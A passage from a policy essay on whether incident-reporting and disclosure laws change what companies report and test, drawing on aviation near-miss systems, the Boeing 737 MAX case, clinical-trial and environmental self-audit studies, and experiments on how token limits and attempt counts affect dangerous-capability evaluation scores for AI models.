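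NASA took over in April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold. The FAA had already been offering immunity, so immunity can't explain the rise. But NASA, unlike the FAA, could not punish anyone, and it removed the names before the FAA saw the reports. The FAA had also persuaded the main aviation organisations to recommend the system to their members, and had dropped the names of airlines and aircraft models from the database. The tenfold rise reflects the combined effect of these changes. Hazards are unlikely to have become ten times as common in a year, so most of the increase must have come from people being more willing to report them.

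An AI developer has similar reasons to care about who receives its report. In California, the emergency office receives incident reports and the attorney general brings enforcement cases. This separation is weaker than the one between NASA and the FAA, because the emergency office knows who reported and may pass the report on.

### What immunity costs in enforcement

The original NASA scheme protected everyone involved in an incident as soon as one person reported it. In March 1979, FAA administrator Langhorne Bond proposed to abolish this "blanket immunity" and keep only the anonymity. Bond told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and had been unable to bring another 116 because of the immunity, about a quarter of the total. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have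 come close to a violation.

Bond's critics thought the FAA was blaming immunity for its own failings. Congressman John Burton, who chaired the responsible subcommittee, calculated that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed. He found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures in another 40%. NASA's managers examined about 3,300 FAA enquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. In 21 of these, the immunity didn't apply and the FAA could have gone ahead, but its staff seem not to have known the rules.

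The compromise that took effect in July 1979 protects only the person who reports, and it allows the FAA to finish its investigation and record a violation. Reynard believes the broader immunity would eventually have brought down the system because it restricted enforcement too much.

Before its immunity was narrowed, the system received more than 5,000 reports a year. By 1997 it received 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). Air traffic grew much less than sixfold over those years, though pilots also had more time to learn about the system and trust it. The narrower immunity did not stop them from reporting. A law for AI developers could probably also exclude reckless conduct from protection, or limit how often a company may claim it, without losing most of the reports.

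### Denmark before and after 2001

Denmark provides evidence on secrecy as well as punishment. In 1997 its freedom of information law required the aviation authority to release the contents of incident reports. Airlines complained, and the accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a set of slides by its director of quality and analysis.

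People probably stopped reporting because they expected to read about themselves in a newspaper. The slides contain no evidence that flying became twice as safe in two years, or that Denmark had begun to punish pilots more severely. However, they give only the ratio, so they don't show how much the number of reports normally varied from year to year.

Denmark's parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. Pilots, controllers and others now had to report occurrences, the aviation authority could not prosecute them on the basis of what they reported, and officials could not disclose the reports. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, breaching this confidentiality is an offence. In *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a Danish paper for an international conference, the authority said that flight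 safety reports had risen by more than 75%. It received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 24% concerned air traffic control, where staff had previously left a substantial number of occurrences unreported.

Part of the 75% rise may have been recovery. If reports had stayed at their 1998 level until the new law, a 75% rise would have brought them to only 88% of the 1996 level. The duty, the secrecy and the immunity also began on the same day, so it isn't possible to tell from the Danish figures which of them people responded to. The drop after 1997 suggests that secrecy was important, because the forced disclosure came before the duty and the immunity existed.

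Unlike the Canadian hospitals, the Danish aviation system kept up its reporting. By March 2007 the authority had received 20,722 reports, an average of about 3,700 a year. This steady reporting makes changes in one kind of event easier to interpret. In autumn 2002 the authority ran a campaign against runway incursions, which occur when an aircraft enters a runway without permission. Reports of incursions by private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006.

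The campaign probably made pilots more willing to report at first and more careful later. Reports may also have fallen because pilots grew tired of reporting this mistake, and the authority had no independent count to rule that out. Similarly, an official who sees incident reports from AI developers double in a year cannot tell from the number alone whether the models have become more dangerous or the companies more honest.

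### Losses after the report arrives

Near-miss counts can also be wrong because the regulator loses reports. After three-quarters of American air traffic controllers lost their jobs in the 1981 strike, the FAA often cited a fall in near-miss reports as evidence that flying was as safe as before. A consumer group doubted this and used the freedom of information law to obtain the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions. The group found that a significant number were missing from the national database, according to *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987), a study for the US Congress. The FAA later acknowledged that near misses had risen steadily since the strike.

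FAA staff had entered a report only after an inspector had investigated it. Inspectors never investigated some reports, and others never reached headquarters. When the FAA corrected its figures, the count for 1983 rose from 286 to 475 and the count for 1984 from 299 to 589. The original totals had therefore left out 40% and 49% of the reports pilots had filed. More immunity would not have fixed this undercount, because pilots had already filed the missing reports.

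From January 1985 the FAA logged every report on arrival, and that year it counted 758 from pilots and crew. It said this number was not comparable with earlier ones, because it had also put new emphasis on reporting. There were 24 midair collisions in 1985, the second-lowest total in 20 years. Reports rose as collisions fell, which fits Tamuz's warning that changes in the number of voluntary reports do not reliably indicate changes in safety.

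The reports the FAA received were also subjective, because it accepted any encounter that a pilot believed was a near miss, whatever the distance between the aircraft. It then sorted them into "critical", where the aircraft had passed within 100 feet of each other, "potential" and "no hazard". An AI regulator will need similar categories if it wants to track trends and not just count reports. Otherwise, a company that reports every odd log entry would look more dangerous than one that reports only disasters.

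### Checking reports against radar

Radar records make it possible to count incidents without relying on anyone to report them. In the early 1980s NTSB investigators compared radar alerts and stored flight tracks with the FAA's files. They found several cases in which aircraft had come closer together than the rules allowed, with no record of a report or an investigation. Controllers had reason not to report, because their employer used the same records to judge their performance. Tamuz argues that when an organisation uses the information it collects about errors to punish people, it unintentionally discourages them from disclosing errors.

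In 1984 the FAA installed software at its en-route traffic centres that raised an alarm whenever two aircraft got too close, so recording an error no longer depended on a controller admitting it. A rise in recorded errors after such a change is very weak evidence that safety has worsened, because the software also catches mistakes that controllers would previously have kept to themselves or never noticed.

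The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the approach control facility at Dallas-Fort Worth, which did not yet have automatic detection software, had intentionally misclassified controllers' errors. Quality Digest reported that the FAA removed the manager and assistant manager from their posts, ordered unannounced audits and moved up the installation of the software. But software that measures distance can't determine whether the pilot or the controller was at fault, so people still have to decide how to classify the event. AI developers face much harder judgments when they apply California's definition of a critical safety incident.

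The largest independent count comes from Washington, where an airliner and an army helicopter collided in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB reviewed 39 months of flight data from before the crash. It found 15,214 occasions, about 13 a day, on which a commercial aircraft and a helicopter had passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, according to Aviation Week's *Your Next Accident May Be Hiding In Your Data*. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

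These figures can't be used to calculate an under-reporting rate comparable to the 94% for side effects, because many of the wider passes may have broken no rule and required no report. They do show a failure that better reporting would not have fixed, because the data already existed. The NTSB concluded that the FAA had neither analysed them sufficiently nor acted in time. Something similar happened with the Boeing 757. ASRS analysts noticed that skilled pilots were almost losing control in the turbulent air behind this aircraft, even at the prescribed distance. Tamuz recounts that the information did not reach the right people at the FAA, which acted only after several accidents.

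An auditor could check AI developers' incident reports against the companies' own logs, much as the NTSB used radar, but logs contain nothing about an ability that nobody tested.

### Why a developer is not in a pilot's position

The closest parallel to a pilot who reports to ASRS is an engineer at an AI company who gave a model too much access and later noticed the consequences. The engineer's report would be harder to anonymise than the pilot's. Thousands of pilots fly into Chicago, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so anyone in the industry might recognise the incident from its technical details.

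The company has different interests. An airline gains when its rivals avoid crashes, because a crash frightens passengers away from flying in general and often reveals a danger that all airlines share. In 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided a similar crash on the same approach. The crew told United, which warned its other pilots but had no way to warn TWA. NASA's *ASRS* cites this as one reason for creating a national system.

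An AI developer would also suffer if a rival's model caused a disaster, because new restrictions would probably hit the whole industry. In ordinary times, though, a developer benefits when a rival has to delay a release. A developer's report also concerns a product it wants to sell, rather than one employee's mistake, and may go to a government that can restrict that product. NASA warns that even airlines that run internal reporting schemes may be tempted to suppress information that makes them look bad or puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

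Immunity from punishment also gives a company less reason to report than it gives a pilot. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to take away. A developer fears lost sales and a delayed launch, and no government can sensibly promise to let a company release a dangerous model because it was honest about the danger.

### Boeing's simulator test

Aircraft manufacturers are a better match for AI developers. American rules have long required them to tell the FAA within 24 hours of determining that a defect has caused one of a list of occurrences, such as a fire or a loss of normal control. This is a duty to report events. The Boeing 737 MAX case shows how a manufacturer handled an alarming test result before anything had gone wrong.

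Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a false reading from one sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US House transportation committee investigated for 18 months and published its findings in September 2020.

The committee found that in 2012 Boeing had used a simulator to test how a pilot would respond if MCAS switched on by mistake. Boeing's test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis relied on federal guidance that assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the test result with the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Some of the Boeing employees who knew about the result were authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf.

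The result was a good reason to run more tests because test pilots are probably quicker than most, although a single session with one pilot doesn't establish how long pilots in general would take. The regulator could have demanded more tests if it had known about the result. Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid questions about pilots' reactions. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

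Boeing later changed MCAS so it could also operate at low speeds. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about this change. It paid a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. FAA staff had depended on Boeing to tell them what the software could do, much as readers of a system card depend on the developer.

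Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Applicants for approval of a new airliner must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including the workings and possible failures of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. They must also disclose any failure or operating condition that they anticipate or have concluded would be hazardous or catastrophic. A company that knowingly withholds such information faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, the same maximum as in California's AI law.

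The act also weakened manufacturers' control over information. The FAA must approve each employee who does certification work on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with that work. Manufacturers must give staff a confidential way to report hazards without fear of reprisal. California similarly requires large AI developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel, which an engineer could use to report a concealed test result.

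Under the new rules, Boeing would have had to disclose that its test pilot found the failure catastrophic if the company had accepted that judgment. Boeing could still have argued that one pilot's opinion was not the company's conclusion. Because the disclosure duty depends on what the manufacturer anticipates or has concluded, it gives a company little reason by itself to run more simulator tests. The FAA can make up for this by withholding the certificate an airliner needs to carry passengers until the manufacturer has run the tests the agency wants. California, New York and Illinois have no such power over an AI model.

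## Before-and-after studies of whether disclosure laws change how much companies test

To find out whether a duty to report makes companies test less, researchers have to compare how much companies tested before and after a disclosure law. Records of side effects and near misses can't show this. Economists have made the comparison for clinical trials. Surveys and enforcement records also give some evidence about environmental self-audits, in which a company checks whether it is breaking pollution laws.

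### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose a state requires landlords to tell tenants the result of any test for lead in the water, but doesn't require them to test. Landlords order 1,000 tests in the year before the law and 900 in the year after. The law may have caused the drop, but a rise in laboratory fees could have too. In a neighbouring state without the law, the number of tests rises from 1,000 to 1,200 over the same period. A difference-in-differences study subtracts the neighbour's change from the first state's change, and estimates that the law prevented 300 tests (−100 − 200 = −300).

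The estimate is right only if tests in the two states would have followed the same trend without the law. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the trends matched in earlier years. A national law is harder to study because it applies in every state. Researchers then compare fields where the law should have changed testing a lot with fields where it should have changed testing little, and learn only how much more testing changed in the first group.

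### Clinical trials after two American rules

Researchers have done before-and-after studies of both FDAAA, the 2007 law on publishing trial results, and the 2017 rule that strengthened it. In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024), Hsu, Lee and colleagues followed 6,537 new-drug projects at 1,056 companies from 2002 to 2012. They counted a project as suspended if the company announced the suspension or published no progress for four or five years, depending on the phase. In an average year, companies suspended about 11% of projects. Adjusted for project age, the number of competitors and similar factors, the rate was 4.7 percentage points higher after the law than before.

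The financial crisis of 2008 could explain some of that rise, so Hsu and colleagues also compared diseases. In 2004, leading medical journals had announced that they would publish only trials registered in a public database. Hsu and colleagues reasoned that academics, who need publications, had therefore already disclosed a good deal by 2007, so the law should have revealed more about diseases studied mainly by companies. For diseases where the companies' share of projects was 20 percentage points higher, suspensions rose by an extra 4.9% of the average rate, which is only about half a percentage point, and companies started 6.5% fewer new projects.

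They attribute this to companies learning from rivals' failures. Before the law, a company could usually see that a rival had stopped a project, but not the details of what had gone wrong. Seeing a rival stop made it less likely to stop its own project, presumably because it had one competitor fewer. After the law, companies became more likely to stop when a rival did. This change was concentrated among companies with few recent successes, which reacted mainly to suspensions by more successful rivals. Fewer trials don't necessarily harm patients if the abandoned ones had poor prospects. In the more affected fields, approved drugs later had fewer reports of serious side effects.

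The 2017 rule extended the duty to publish results to drugs that the FDA had not approved, so sponsors had to publish many more failures. Wang (2024), in *Learning from Failure*, compared medical conditions where sponsors had published few of their results before the rule with conditions where they had published more. In the July 2024 version of the paper, the rule increased the number of new trials in the first group by 11.9% relative to the second. The increase appeared after a year and lasted, and it remained when Wang left out research related to COVID-19.

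The extra trials were of existing drugs. The number of trials that included at least one new drug did not change significantly, and the estimated change was negative. Wang also compared the wording of trial summaries. After 2017, summaries of new trials became more similar to those of other sponsors' earlier trials with published results, but hardly more similar to those of earlier trials without them. Sponsors evidently read one another's results and built on them, especially for medical conditions in which they had little experience.

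Another of Wang's results looks more like avoidance. After the rule, sponsors that had previously had many trials subject to the duty started fewer such trials than sponsors that had had few, but the two groups did not differ in the total number of trials they started. The first group probably shifted towards trials that the rule exempts, such as Phase I trials. Wang attributes this to worry that competitors would exploit the results, but fear of having to publish failures would produce the same pattern.

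*Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, compares the speed of trials before and after the 2017 rule. Companies published the results of 78% of Phase II trials within two years, up from 68%, and the rise was larger for unsuccessful trials (from 60% to 75%). But the median length of a Phase II trial rose from 700 days to about 900. The share of Phase I trials that companies followed with another trial of the same drug within a year fell from almost 70% to less than 50%. Before the rule, cancer trials had an average of about eight hospitals and other sites taking part after two years, compared with fewer than four under the rule.

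Requiring companies to publish trial results could slow testing, as an invented example shows. A drug trial costs 30 and has a 40% chance of success, and a success earns 100, so starting now is worth 0.4 × 100 − 30 = 10. A rival is already testing a drug so similar that both will work or neither will. If the rival is certain to publish, the company can wait and run its own trial only if the rival's succeeds, which is worth 0.4 × (100 − 30) = 28. If the chance of publication is 50%, waiting is worth (28 + 10) / 2 = 19. If the rival never publishes, waiting is worth no more than starting now and delays the company's trial. A stricter duty to publish therefore makes waiting more attractive, and if every company waits, none of them runs a trial.

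Most of the evidence of a slowdown comes from simple before-and-after comparisons, so trials could have slowed because they became more expensive. Two other findings make it more likely that companies were waiting for other trials' results. Universities and other non-industry sponsors also published many more results after 2017, but their trials slowed much less. Companies' trials slowed most when many trials of related drugs had finished but their results were not yet published, a pattern absent before the rule. The slowdown also remains when Cunningham and colleagues end their data in March 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain it.

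### How more trials, fewer projects and slower trials can all be true

| Study | Rule | Comparison | Main result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | 2007 law | Diseases that mainly companies study, against those with more academic trials | More suspended projects and fewer new ones | Companies learn from rivals' failures and stop |
| Wang | 2017 rule | Conditions with few published results, against those with more | 11.9% more new trials, on existing drugs | Sponsors build on rivals' results |
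| Cunningham and colleagues | 2017 rule | Trials before and after, with non-industry trials as a check | Faster publication, slower trials | Companies wait for rivals' results |

The studies measured different things. Hsu and colleagues counted projects to develop new drugs, while Wang's increase came from existing ones. Cunningham and colleagues measured the length and size of trials, and the number of trials can rise even if each one takes longer.

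Imagine three companies testing new drugs that act on the same protein. The first publishes a failed trial. The second is halfway through a similar trial, which it stops, ending the project. The third had slowed its own trial, opening it at only a few hospitals while it waited for the first company's result. It now starts a trial of an older drug in the kind of patient who did best in the failed trial.

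The percentages are less certain than the explanations. Hsu and colleagues assume that research on diseases with many academic trials was already fairly open by 2007. But Cunningham and colleagues found that in 2010–2016, non-industry sponsors published only about 20% of Phase II results within two years, a far smaller share than companies did. If academics were equally slow before 2007, the comparison group was less open than Hsu and colleagues assume. Some conditions that Wang treats as most affected may even be ones Hsu and colleagues would treat as least affected. Their more direct evidence, on how companies react to rivals' suspensions and whose trials they imitate, depends less on this assumption.

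In all three explanations, a company changes its plans because of what its rivals' trials found or may soon find, whereas a company that avoids a test out of fear is worried about its own result. These studies don't measure that fear, though it could account for part of the drop in new projects. Hsu and colleagues tested their learning explanation on projects that companies suspended, not on projects they never began.

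### Environmental self-audits: choosing whether to look

A company that audits its own factories is in some ways closer to an AI developer than a drug company is. It can often choose whether to look for violations, and it may be penalized for what it finds, as Coors was after it measured the emissions from its brewery. American authorities responded to such cases by reducing the penalties for violations that companies found themselves. Reducing penalties is the reverse of adding a duty to disclose, but it tests the same idea, that fear of the results keeps companies from looking. If that is true, companies should audit themselves more when the penalties are lower.

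The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its Audit Policy in December 1995. As Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) explain in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, the EPA divides a fine into the money a company saved by breaking the rule and an added punishment based on how serious the violation was. It waives the added punishment if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 21 days and corrected it within 60. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify. Many states went further, with privilege laws that keep audit documents out of court and away from regulators, and immunity laws that cancel fines for violations a company finds and discloses.

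The National Conference of State Legislatures, which provides research and training to state lawmakers, surveyed environmental managers at 988 factories in more than 30 states to find out whether these measures had worked. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws...*, report the share of factories that conducted audits:

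| State's approach | Four years earlier | At the time of the survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege and immunity law | 74% | 78% | +4 points |
| Audit policy without a law | 76% | 82% | +6 points |
| Neither | 73% | 80% | +7 points |

The estimated effect on auditing, using difference-in-differences, was −3 percentage points for the laws and −1 for the policies, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The laws didn't seem to affect disclosure either. Among factories that audited, 28% in states with a law had ever told a regulator about a violation they found, compared with 29% in the other two groups.

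The survey is the most direct evidence on whether legal protection makes companies look for problems, but only 41% of the factories replied, and those that never audit may have been the least willing to reply. The survey measured whether a factory audited, and to some extent how often, but not how thoroughly. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance could hide a real difference of a few percentage points. The EPA, which opposed the state laws, paid for the study, and Stoner and Miller were EPA officials, although the agency didn't write the questions or conduct the interviews.

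In states with an audit law, 22% of factories didn't audit. Of these, 47% said a very important reason was that regulators might get the report and use it against them. That is about one in ten of all factories in those states, even though the laws were meant to remove this fear.

Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, looked for an effect on pollution instead. They compared toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states between 1989 and 2003, as states adopted different laws. Privilege laws lowered emissions by 15.7% of the average in one of their main models, and complete immunity raised them by 11.7%. They interpret this to mean that privilege encourages companies to audit, while complete immunity leaves them with too little reason to prevent violations.

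The study contains no data on how many companies audited, so more auditing is only one possible reason for the fall in emissions. The effects of the two laws are also hard to separate because most states that adopted one adopted both. Only four states had privilege without any immunity, and only two had immunity without privilege. For a state with both, the estimates largely cancel out, leaving a reduction of about 4%.

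If their interpretation is right, it is a reason to protect the information in a report rather than forgive the conduct the report describes. The draft AI Incident Reporting Act takes roughly this approach.

### What companies told the EPA

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities under the Audit Policy, and the EPA presented this as a success. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations disclosed in 137 Audit Policy cases with violations that the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement.

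Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations that companies disclosed, but only 17% of those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Most of the other violations the EPA found involved problems such as illegal discharges and permit breaches. Before any reduction, the average fine per violation was $5,674 under the Audit Policy and $17,800 in the ordinary cases that the EPA decided without going to court. The telephone company GTE alone disclosed hundreds of violations, mostly failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites.

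The policy itself partly explains this pattern, because it excludes violations that may cause serious harm. The structure of the fines also matters. Let *x* be the share of the fine that the EPA waives and *p* the chance that it would discover the violation anyway. A company that reports itself pays 1 − *x* of the fine, and a company that keeps quiet expects to pay *p* of it. Reporting is therefore cheaper if

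*p* > 1 − *x*

The EPA waived about 98% of GTE's fine, so reporting made sense for GTE if the chance of discovery was above 2%. A factory that had saved a lot of money by not replacing a filter might have only half its fine waived, so it would gain from reporting only if the chance of discovery was above 50%.

Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest other reasons too. Paperwork violations may be cheaper to find, and illegal emissions are more likely to lead to private lawsuits. Some companies may also have disclosed minor violations as a distraction. The EPA's records don't show which reason mattered most. They also don't show how much companies audited, because a company could find a serious leak and repair it without telling anyone.

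An AI law that protected companies when they reported minor findings, but not serious ones, could produce a similar mix of reports. The number of reports would be a poor measure of the law's success, because a regulator might receive dozens about models that behaved oddly in a test and none about a model that gave useful help with a pathogen.

### Inspections as a reason to look

Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, works out when it pays a company to audit itself and report what it finds. Let *A* be the cost of the audit, *p* the chance that the factory is violating a rule, *s* the chance that inspectors would discover the violation, *F* the full fine and *R* the reduced fine for reporting. For a company that hasn't already chosen to spend more on compliance, the audit pays if

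*A* + *pR* < *psF*

Suppose *p* is 20%, the full fine is $1 million and the reduced fine is $100,000. If inspectors would discover one violation in four, a factory expects to pay $50,000 in fines if it doesn't audit and $20,000 in reduced fines if it does, so the audit is worthwhile if it costs less than $30,000. Complete immunity would raise this limit to $50,000. Doubling the chance of discovery, with the reduced fine still in place, would raise it to $80,000. If inspectors would never discover the violation, the audit isn't worth paying for even with complete immunity.

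The survey of factories fits this reasoning. About 90% of them said that checking their compliance and finding violations before inspectors did were very important reasons to audit. Stoner and Miller also report that in 1996 the EPA wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest, offering reduced penalties to mills that audited themselves and warning that inspections would begin in 1997. Twelve of the 22 disclosed violations.

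Missouri's rock-crushing companies were legally required to test how much dust their plants released, but the EPA found that most had never done so. It gave them three months to come forward and pay a reduced penalty. Forty-five companies reported violations at 70 plants, paid about $20,000 each on average and completed the missing tests. The EPA then pursued companies that had stayed silent, and settled the last of those cases for about $400,000. There was no comparison group, and the companies faced the threat of enforcement as well as the offer, so it's unclear what the reduced penalty would have achieved by itself. But the legal requirement had clearly not been enough to make most companies test while nobody checked.

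Larger studies have had similar results. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reviews findings that factories are more likely to report their own violations if regulators have recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled out their industry for attention. Toffel and Short also found that factories that reported themselves went on to have fewer inspections and better compliance records. Some of these factories may have been improving anyway, and more reporting doesn't prove more auditing, because a company might simply admit to violations it already knew about.

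Researchers can't easily tell whether disclosure policies change how much companies audit themselves because, as Stafford notes, factories don't have to tell the EPA that they have an audit programme. Stafford therefore studied inspections and violations at about 9,500 facilities that produced or handled hazardous waste. After the EPA's Audit Policy began, inspectors paid less attention than before to facilities with a violation in the previous year. States with their own self-reporting policies also inspected less. Because penalties and inspections can change together, it is hard to tell which of them companies responded to.

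These findings seem to conflict with the model by Dahm and colleagues, in which government inspections reduce private testing, because the firms have different motives. Firms in the model test to win buyers' trust, while factories audit mainly to avoid fines, so the prospect of an inspection gives factories a reason to audit. An AI developer may have both motives, so outside evaluations could either discourage or encourage its own testing.

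### Which findings carry over to AI

A drug company can't get approval to sell a new drug without clinical trials, though a duty to publish the results may make it wait, choose a different drug or abandon a project. An AI developer in the United States can release a model without testing whether it can help users work with pathogens, unless its own safety framework promises such a test. So the fact that drug companies kept running trials after 2007 and 2017 gives little reassurance that US AI developers would keep testing. It is more relevant to the EU, where the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models.

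Waiting for rivals' results is probably a minor problem in AI. A Phase II trial takes two years or more, while a developer can run many capability tests in days and releases a new model every few months. A developer would lose more by waiting than it would save on the test. A rival's result is also a weaker substitute for its own, since models may differ in training and safeguards. But the finding that companies learn from published failures suggests that disclosure has a benefit. If one developer reports that its model can help a novice with laboratory work, others have a reason to check theirs.

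Wang's evidence that sponsors shifted towards exempt trials is more worrying. California's transparency reports cover the assessments a developer conducts under its safety framework. A developer could keep its framework short and do its more revealing tests as ordinary research. It would then learn what its model can do and might add safeguards, but the results would not appear in its public report. Counting only published tests would make this look like a fall in testing.

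Self-audits are more relevant to whether fear of a bad result stops companies from looking for problems. The survey shows no sign that legal protection led many more factories to audit themselves, so a promise of immunity may do little by itself to make AI developers test more. But most of the factories were already auditing and were subject to inspection. If a developer doesn't test for an AI capability, the chance that anyone else will discover it may be close to zero until somebody misuses the model. In that case, by Stafford's calculation, even complete immunity gives a company no reason to pay for a test. The European Commission's power to evaluate models itself could give companies a reason, as could the extra assessments that the FRONTIER Act would let a federal official order. California, New York and Illinois have nothing equivalent.

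Neither group of studies examined a law like California's SB 53, which requires companies to report test results but lets them choose which tests to run. A difference-in-differences study of SB 53 would be difficult because the law covers all the large American developers. Researchers could instead compare tests of different capabilities within each company. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with biological weapons but not automated AI research. If biology tests became rarer or weaker after January 2026 while tests of AI research did not, the law would be a plausible cause. But there are so few developers that one company's decision to retire an outdated set of tests could outweigh any effect of the law.

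## Experiments on how far a dangerous-capability test result can be trusted

A developer can run every test it promised, publish each score honestly, and still be wrong about what its model can do, so counting its tests before and after a law wouldn't show whether the tests were any good. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have measured some sources of such errors, and a few of the errors are large enough to move a model across a danger threshold.

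### How much a score depends on effort

Most tests limit how long a model may work on a task, usually by capping the number of tokens (word fragments) it can read and write. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured what happens when testers raise that cap. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted tasks from five public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, it was told whether each answer was correct.

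| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (programming) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
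| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points, on its own scale |

The programming scores barely rose because the usual limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two programming benchmarks by about 25%. The mathematics figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

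Letting a model submit more than one answer also raised scores, by between 6.4 points in mathematics and 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. On that exam the gain was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The higher figure is probably the better guide for cyberattacks, because a model that tries to break into a computer finds out at once whether it has succeeded, but someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may wait days to learn that it was wrong. Even the lower figure may overstate what the models can do, because it counts any correct answer among many, and a user without feedback wouldn't know which one to trust.

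Cyberattack tests are especially sensitive to the token limit. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens. AISI also estimates the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about 2 hours to 14. If a law set its threshold at a full working day, the same model could fall above or below it depending on the token limit. In a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a developer that stopped at 10 million could truthfully have reported that its model failed.

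Cost is a weak reason to set a low token limit. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security company Irregular, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average. At that price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Further gains become expensive, because the success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled.

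These experiments used simple methods that work on any benchmark, without retraining the models or building special tools for each task, so they probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that testers match the effort of a motivated attacker, including extra training. It acknowledges that testers have no clear point at which to stop, because further improvement is always possible. Officials who enforce the EU Code's similar standard can at least ask whether the score was still rising when the test stopped, in which case the model can do more than the score suggests.

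Outside evaluators may not have time to find out how far a test result can be trusted. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What "not observed" rules out

Suppose a model fails a hacking task 20 times out of 20, and the developer reports that it did not observe the capability. The model may still be able to do the task, and simply have been unlucky. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is

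(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, testers can rule out a success rate above 13.9% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would make 20 straight failures less than 5% likely. They can't rule out any rate up to 13.9%.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible with the result | Chance that a model with a 5% success rate shows nothing |
|---|---|---|
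| 5 | 45.1% | 0.77 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 0.36 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.006 |

A report that a capability was "not observed" means little unless it gives the number of attempts. After five failures, the model might still succeed almost half the time. After 100 failures, a reader can be fairly sure that it succeeds at most about one time in 33.

A success rate of 5% can matter a great deal, because an attacker who can use the model 100 times has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. The danger is smaller if each failure sets the attacker back, for instance by alerting the defenders or using up a month of laboratory work.

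The calculation assumes independent attempts at one task under the same conditions. A hundred attempts at a low token limit give a good estimate of the success rate at that limit, but not at a higher one. They also do not show how well the model would do on a different task that needs the same skill.

Requiring repeated successes guards against lucky results but makes rare abilities harder to detect. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as able to do a task only if it succeeded in at least two of five attempts. A model that solves a task 20% of the time would meet that threshold only 26% of the time. The rule is sensible for comparing generations of models, but a test meant to catch a rare and dangerous ability should treat a single success as a reason to run more attempts.

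### Written tests and laboratory work

More attempts and larger limits make a score more accurate, but the test may still measure the wrong thing. Most biology tests use written questions, while making a weapon takes laboratory work. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A METR researcher then helped run a trial of whether such models help beginners.

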